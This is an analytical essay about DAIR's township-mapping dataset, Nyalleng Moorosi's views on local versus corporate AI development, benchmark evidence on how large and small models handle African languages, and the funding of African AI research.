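The paper calls the dataset publicly available, but people have to apply for it and may use it only for non-commercial purposes. Banks and insurers could otherwise use a map of townships to charge their residents more. "That's why we try to be gate keepers," Sefala told the Internet Health Report.

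Moorosi co-authored a version of the data for a machine-learning competition, released in June 2023 (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge Data*). The competition ran that July and August (CodaLab, *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge*, 2023). In February 2024, the four-class map went into Harvard's public data archive as Sefala's *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Dataset* (2024). DAIR also put a map online where residents and others can report wrong labels.

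In January 2024, DAIR gave the data to the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute. MIT Technology Review reported that month that the council was using it to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Of the data's uses, this was the closest to the project's original purpose, but it was too early to tell whether any spending had changed.

Sefala also hoped to help Ndifuna Ukwazi, a Cape Town group that campaigns for affordable housing on public land. Satellite images are less useful for that work. The team told MIT Technology Review that over 70 percent of South Africa's land was vacant, but the dataset counts all land without buildings as vacant, including fields and mountains. Campaigners also need to know who owns a plot. Ndifuna Ukwazi's own map, based on five years of research, shows 2,700 vacant or underused parcels of public land in Cape Town.

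### What Google and DAIR each contributed

When the Associated Press asked Gebru for DAIR projects that might not have happened elsewhere, she named this one (*Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew*, 2022), though most of the work had already been done elsewhere. Sefala finished her master's degree in February 2021 and became a DAIR fellow that August, the month she submitted the paper and four months before DAIR's public launch. Gebru was at Google for more than two years of the project. Both the paper and the poster list Moorosi's affiliation as Google. The paper's acknowledgements include Google, for a research award and computing credits, as well as the South African government, the CSIR, the Deep Learning Indaba, Nvidia and DAIR.

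Google employees could therefore do this kind of research, partly with Google's money. But the study is weak evidence of how the company treats unwelcome findings, because it didn't examine a Google product. Google also had less power to stop this study than it had to stop the Waymo study of pedestrians, because the data came from South African institutions and Sefala, Klein and Mfupe all worked or studied outside the company.

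In her comments to the Associated Press, Gebru focused on who did the research. She said Sefala had grown up in a township and was not "swooping in" on somebody else's community. The project supports her argument, since the students' knowledge of their home provinces and Sefala's corrections both improved the labels. But the students came from a public university, and Sefala was studying there when she began. DAIR's clearest contribution was later employing her to keep working on the data long after her degree ended. The public map and the arrangement with the Human Sciences Research Council both date from those years.

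## What Moorosi says about independent and corporate research

### Her statements at Google

Around the time Google's Accra laboratory opened, Moorosi told CNN why AI often fails people who live far from its makers. When you build something, she said, "you think it will only work for the world you know", and you forget that it may be good enough to end up in "foreign neighbourhoods". The Reporter's *Nyalleng puts Lesotho on the map*, which carried the remarks in her home country, also quotes her as saying that AI "sometimes displays a real-world bias" because it works with the data people feed into it. The newspaper paraphrases her solution as including more Africans in gathering the data. She gave Techpoint Africa a similar answer about diverse data.

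Google could easily accept this criticism. If the problem was in the data, the company could correct it by hiring people like Moorosi, as it had just done.

In a 2019 article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, *Artificial intelligence can sort out most of Africa's problems*, she also described an earlier project. Kruger National Park in South Africa had too few rangers for its size, and the authorities had asked for help against rhino poachers. Moorosi's team combined the park's past records with data on weather, geography and animal behaviour to make a grid map showing the probability that poachers would appear in each square. The map changed daily as new data came in. The article doesn't say whether poaching fell. In the reporter's paraphrase, Moorosi thought that AI had already worked in African settings and that the task now was to scale up the benefits.

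### Her essay and comments at DAIR

At DAIR, Moorosi has written about who should build the technology. Her undated essay on the institute's website, *Decentralized, Locally-Tailored Technology*, begins with Lesotho's two legal systems. British colonial rule introduced one, whose courts impose fines and imprisonment. The other comes from Basotho custom, and local chiefs oversee its courts with their advisers and community members. If a neighbour's cattle destroy a family's corn, a customary court might order the neighbour to share their own harvest for three seasons. Moorosi says the customary courts are faster and less punitive, and that an outsider designing a "more efficient" system might overlook the priorities behind them.

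She finds the same pattern among technologists who spoke at a workshop she co-organised. Caleb, a Māori researcher from New Zealand, first asks whether a possible collaborator will respect his community's right to control the use of its language, which colonisers banned for generations. Kathleen, who develops language tools in Kenya, hesitates to build anything for Standard Swahili, which Moorosi describes as a product of Western missionaries. Kathleen worries that such tools would push out older forms of the language.

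As her own example, Moorosi proposes a market that farmers in Lesotho could run on their phones by speaking everyday Sesotho, so that people who can't read or type could use it too. One feature would match a man who has spare sheep and wants a cow with someone who has a spare cow and wants sheep, without either naming a price. She thinks the market could reduce food waste and make fresh produce cheaper, but she has not built it. To make it possible, she asks for investment in local talent, funding that values different approaches, and research facilities that put community benefit ahead of "global scalability".

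The essay explains persuasively why outsiders miss things, but it is less persuasive when Moorosi concludes that "communities know best what solutions will work for them", because people within a community disagree. Plenty of Kenyans use Standard Swahili and might want the tools that Kathleen is reluctant to build, and someone who loses out under custom may prefer the colonial court to the chief's. Local builders are more likely to know about these disagreements, but they also have a side in them.

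Moorosi said in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 that a company job is the "prize" for many people who attend the Deep Learning Indaba, the African machine-learning conference she helped to found. She wants more homegrown ventures, and she wants African governments to include labour protections and mineral rights in their AI strategies.

Her explanation of why AI fails has hardly changed since Accra. She says builders design for the world they know, and she said much the same about the reviewers who called the township study "too niche". The Kruger map was already a local tool for a local problem. Her remedy has changed. At Google she wanted Africans to help gather the data, while at DAIR she wants them to own the technology and receive the proceeds. Her earlier enthusiasm for scaling up is also slightly at odds with the essay, although spreading a useful tool across Africa is different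 from designing one product for the whole world. These differences are weak evidence that she changed her mind, since an engineer giving interviews at her employer's new laboratory is unlikely to question whether the employer should own the results.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October 2026 with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, but he argued from safety rather than local ownership. Moorosi doesn't mention catastrophic risk from AI in her DAIR essay or her interviews with The Standard, Techpoint Africa and ZDNET.

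### The case for many small models

DAIR also makes a more technical argument in *Many models for many people*, which presents a project to counter large companies' "one giant model for everything" approach by supporting small organisations that build models for specific tasks. DAIR lists the project among both Moorosi's and Gebru's work, but the linked Fast Company interview carries Gebru's photograph, and the linked paper is probably one Gebru wrote with Asmelash Teka Hadgu and Paul Azunre. Moorosi's essay never discusses the size of models. Her barter market could run on a small model from Maseru or an enormous one from California, as long as people in Lesotho designed and controlled the service. The case for small models therefore comes mainly from her colleagues, though it suits her essay well.

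Hadgu is a DAIR fellow who co-founded Lesan, a translation company for languages such as Amharic and Tigrinya. Azunre co-founded Ghana NLP, which makes translation and speech tools for Ghanaian languages. With Gebru, they argued that Meta and Google exaggerate how reliably their general models translate hundreds of languages. Rebernik (2023), writing for Design Observer, quotes their concern that speakers end up with "subpar products that are advertised as high quality". They also thought the claims hurt specialist organisations, presumably because customers are less likely to pay a small company for work that Meta says it has already done.

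They also object to how large companies collect data for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training, however many people speak them. Hadgu speaks Amharic and Tigrinya, and he built Lesan's dataset from local newspapers and radio. In *AI for the world, or just the West?*, he says that for its No Language Left Behind project, Meta instead scraped whatever it could find and processed it automatically.

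Azunre complained that Facebook had released a model built on Ghana NLP's data and then invited the group to apply for funding. He recalled replying, "Just pay us." Gebru told the AI Now Institute that Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, had kept control of its language data. It refused to license the data to an American company because its work had to serve Māori people first.

### How well large models handle African languages

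The argument about quality, unlike those about money and control, depends on large models working better in some languages than in others. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), in *AfroBench*, compared 12 large language models on African languages. By 2025 they had expanded the benchmark to 64 languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets, though 60 percent of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 59.6 points across all the tasks and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.5. The best open model, which anyone can download and modify, was Google's Gemma 2 27B, with 47.7.

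To compare results with English, the researchers used a shorter version with seven tasks and 14 African languages. GPT-4o scored 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. Gemma 2 scored nearly as high as GPT-4o in English but averaged 43.5 in the African languages. Scores were generally higher for languages with more text on the web. They were highest in Swahili, which has about 2.4 gigabytes, and lowest in Wolof, which has 5 megabytes.

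On tasks that had training data, small specialised models averaged 70.4 points, about 11.5 more than the best large model. They were far ahead at finding names in a text (84.6 against 40.7 for GPT-4o) and at working out what a user wants (93.7 against 74.0), but slightly behind at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison favours the small models because they had trained on examples of each task, while the large models mostly worked from instructions alone. However, anyone who wants a tool for one job can also collect examples to train it.

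These results support task-specific models more than local ones. The specialised translator that beat GPT-4o and Gemini in AfroBench was Meta's No Language Left Behind model, whose data Hadgu criticised. AfroLlama, an open model given extra training in five African languages, averaged 19.3, while a Llama model of the same size without that training averaged 28.6.

Have large models caught up since? Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, list scores for two later models on the same short version:

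| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The gap shrank by 6.6 points between the Gemini models and by 5.1 between the OpenAI models, but the OpenAI change came mostly from a lower English score. The English scores look unreliable. Gemini 2.0 scored 63.0 on an English reading test where the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7, and Llama 4 scored 11.2 on an English test with four possible answers, where guessing should give about 25. The scoring software most likely failed to recognise many correct answers. Translation into African languages, which doesn't depend on picking a lettered option, improved from 44.2 to 49.6 points between the Gemini models and from 43.6 to 47.3 between the OpenAI models.

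Later models improved much more. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) examined translations of scientific texts. GPT-4o had a fluency score of 1.3 in Amharic, its worst among six African languages, while GPT-5.4 scored 3.6. The score for accuracy errors in Amharic fell from 5.5 to 1.4. The fluency score in Luganda rose from 2.0 to 3.8. In March 2025 Hadgu called ChatGPT "utterly broken" in Amharic and Tigrinya. The GPT-4o result suggests he had good reason, but for Amharic at least, that description was out of date a year later.

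Models still did better in English in spring 2026. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested whether they could check claims about African culture and news. Given the relevant evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5 in English and averaged 81.9 across ten African languages, from 89.7 in Amharic down to 71.2 in Swahili. Swahili had been the strongest African language in AfroBench, so scores don't depend only on how much text a language has on the web. Companies have released newer models since, and the gap may well be smaller now.

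None of these tests measures speech, which Moorosi's market would depend on. They also leave out most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Large models are also less impressive at some narrow tasks. *AfroScope* (2026) trained models to identify a text's language and concluded that general-purpose models can't replace them for African languages. Its best model scored 97.9 out of 100 on the paper's own test of 640 languages, but 77.9 on a separate test of 117.

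Large models also cost more to use in African languages. Language models divide text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Companies design this division mainly around the languages with the most text, so words in other languages break into more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured how many tokens each language needs compared with English. With one of OpenAI's recent systems for dividing text, Swahili needs 1.5 times as many tokens, Zulu 2.3 times and Amharic 7.4 times. A clinic or school that works in Amharic would therefore pay about seven times as much to process the same text as it would in English. Companies can reduce this disadvantage by dividing text differently. Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English.

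### Local models built on foreign ones

Building a good model from scratch is difficult when so little text exists. African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of FineWeb2, a collection of over 4 billion web documents in languages other than English, according to Azime and colleagues. "We simply don't have the volume," Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand says in *As AI giants duel, the Global South builds its own brainpower* (Biyela, Rageh and Rather, 2025). Rosman helped lead the development of InkubaLM, which covers five African languages and has only 0.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He says it performs comparably to much larger models.

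A cheaper method is to train an open model further on African text. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) did this with several small models and roughly doubled a Llama model's average score for translating from English, from 18.4 to 36.7. In Sesotho, the language of Moorosi's imagined market, the score rose from 13.3 to 53.8. But a small Gemma model barely improved in Sesotho after further training, from 14.9 to 16.8, and the Llama model did not improve in Wolof. The gains therefore depend heavily on the starting model, and the languages with the least text may gain the least.

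The extra training can also make a model worse at other things. In *AfrIFact*, the African version of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 34.7 in African languages, against 52.3 for Google's instruction-trained version. An African version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, scored 35.0 in one test setting and 71.2 in another. It also scored 35.4 in English in the first setting, so the problem was probably the task format, not the languages. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) likewise found that models adapted to African languages were worse language tutors than the originals. It suggested that their extra training, which included code and mathematics, was poorly suited to teaching English speakers an African language.

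Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025), in *Sunflower*, offer a better example of what Moorosi wants. They work for Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, and argue that developers should cover one region at a time, because the leading companies serve the most widely spoken languages first and leave gaps elsewhere. Their two models understand most Ugandan languages better than any earlier model. The models are not small, at 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Sunbird built them on Qwen.

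African developers who build a local model on Qwen or Gemma decide which languages to add and who may use their data. Those powers matter more to Moorosi's argument than who trained the original model. The developers still depend on Alibaba or Google for new models, and would fall behind if the companies stopped releasing open ones. They could keep using the copies they had already downloaded, while customers of a closed model could lose access entirely.

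Google published Moorosi's own work on compressed models and gives away Gemma, so Gebru went too far when she told the AI Now Institute that large laboratories won't research efficient methods and give the results away. A company that sells access to very large models does have less reason to make small ones excellent, but it still has some.

### Who pays

Even research that exposes large models' failings relies on the companies that make them. Running AfroBench cost about $2,500 each for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus $1,200 for open models. Ojo and colleagues thank Microsoft for funding, and Google and OpenAI for credits, but they published results unflattering to Google's and OpenAI's models. Researchers who need credits for their next study may still be more careful about how they criticise.

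The Indaba has similar ties to companies. Moustapha Cisse, who led Google's Accra laboratory, told Techpoint Africa that Google was sponsoring it. Microsoft (2025) sponsored that year's event in Kigali and called itself a "longtime partner". The conference had 988 in-person attendees, 390 travel grants, and 38 sponsors and partners, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026). Many students probably could not have come without that money. Sponsors presumably also hope to recruit, which may be part of why so many attendees see a company job as the goal.

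Deep Learning Indaba's own *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans* (2024) asked whether the community was producing "the facade of benefits while exacerbating inequity" and serving authoritarian governments or large technology companies. The Indaba has so many sponsors that it might be able to bear losing one over a critical talk, but that depends on how much each pays.

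Lelapa AI, the Johannesburg company behind InkubaLM, is the sort of homegrown venture Moorosi would like to see more of. It serves businesses and nonprofits, and hopes to bring back African engineers who left to work abroad. It had raised $2.5 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures, Atlantica Ventures and Jeff Dean, according to *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa*. Dean was then Google's AI chief and had defended the company's treatment of Gebru's paper. But he invested privately, and an investor in a small company has far less power than Google had over Gebru's paper, unless the investment comes with control. Lelapa also published InkubaLM's training data with the model, which many larger companies refuse to do.

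Commercial independence is hard to sustain. Pratik Desai, who founded an Indian company that gives farmers advice in their own languages, told Biyela and colleagues that "the return on investment is low" because people with money to spend still work in English. One possible answer is the Esethu Framework, from Rosman's team, which requires developers to collect speech from native speakers and put revenue from the recordings back into tools for under-resourced languages. This is close to the future described in Moorosi's essay, in which speakers share in the proceeds, but so far the framework has only been tested in a pilot in isiXhosa.

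Large companies can give away resources that small ones struggle to afford. Google has released an open collection of African speech called WAXAL, and Microsoft has launched Paza, a project to test and build speech recognition for low-resource languages (both appear in Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI*). Work like this could make a voice market in Sesotho cheaper to build, but the companies choose which languages to include and when to stop.

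DAIR avoids company control by relying mostly on foundations, though Gebru worries about that dependence too. This still seems to put DAIR in a better position to criticise AI companies, since the foundations don't sell language models. But foundation grants are a poor way to pay for the computing that large models need, or for hundreds of engineering jobs. If Moorosi wants Indaba graduates to have good options other than company jobs, governments and African businesses will have to provide much of the money.
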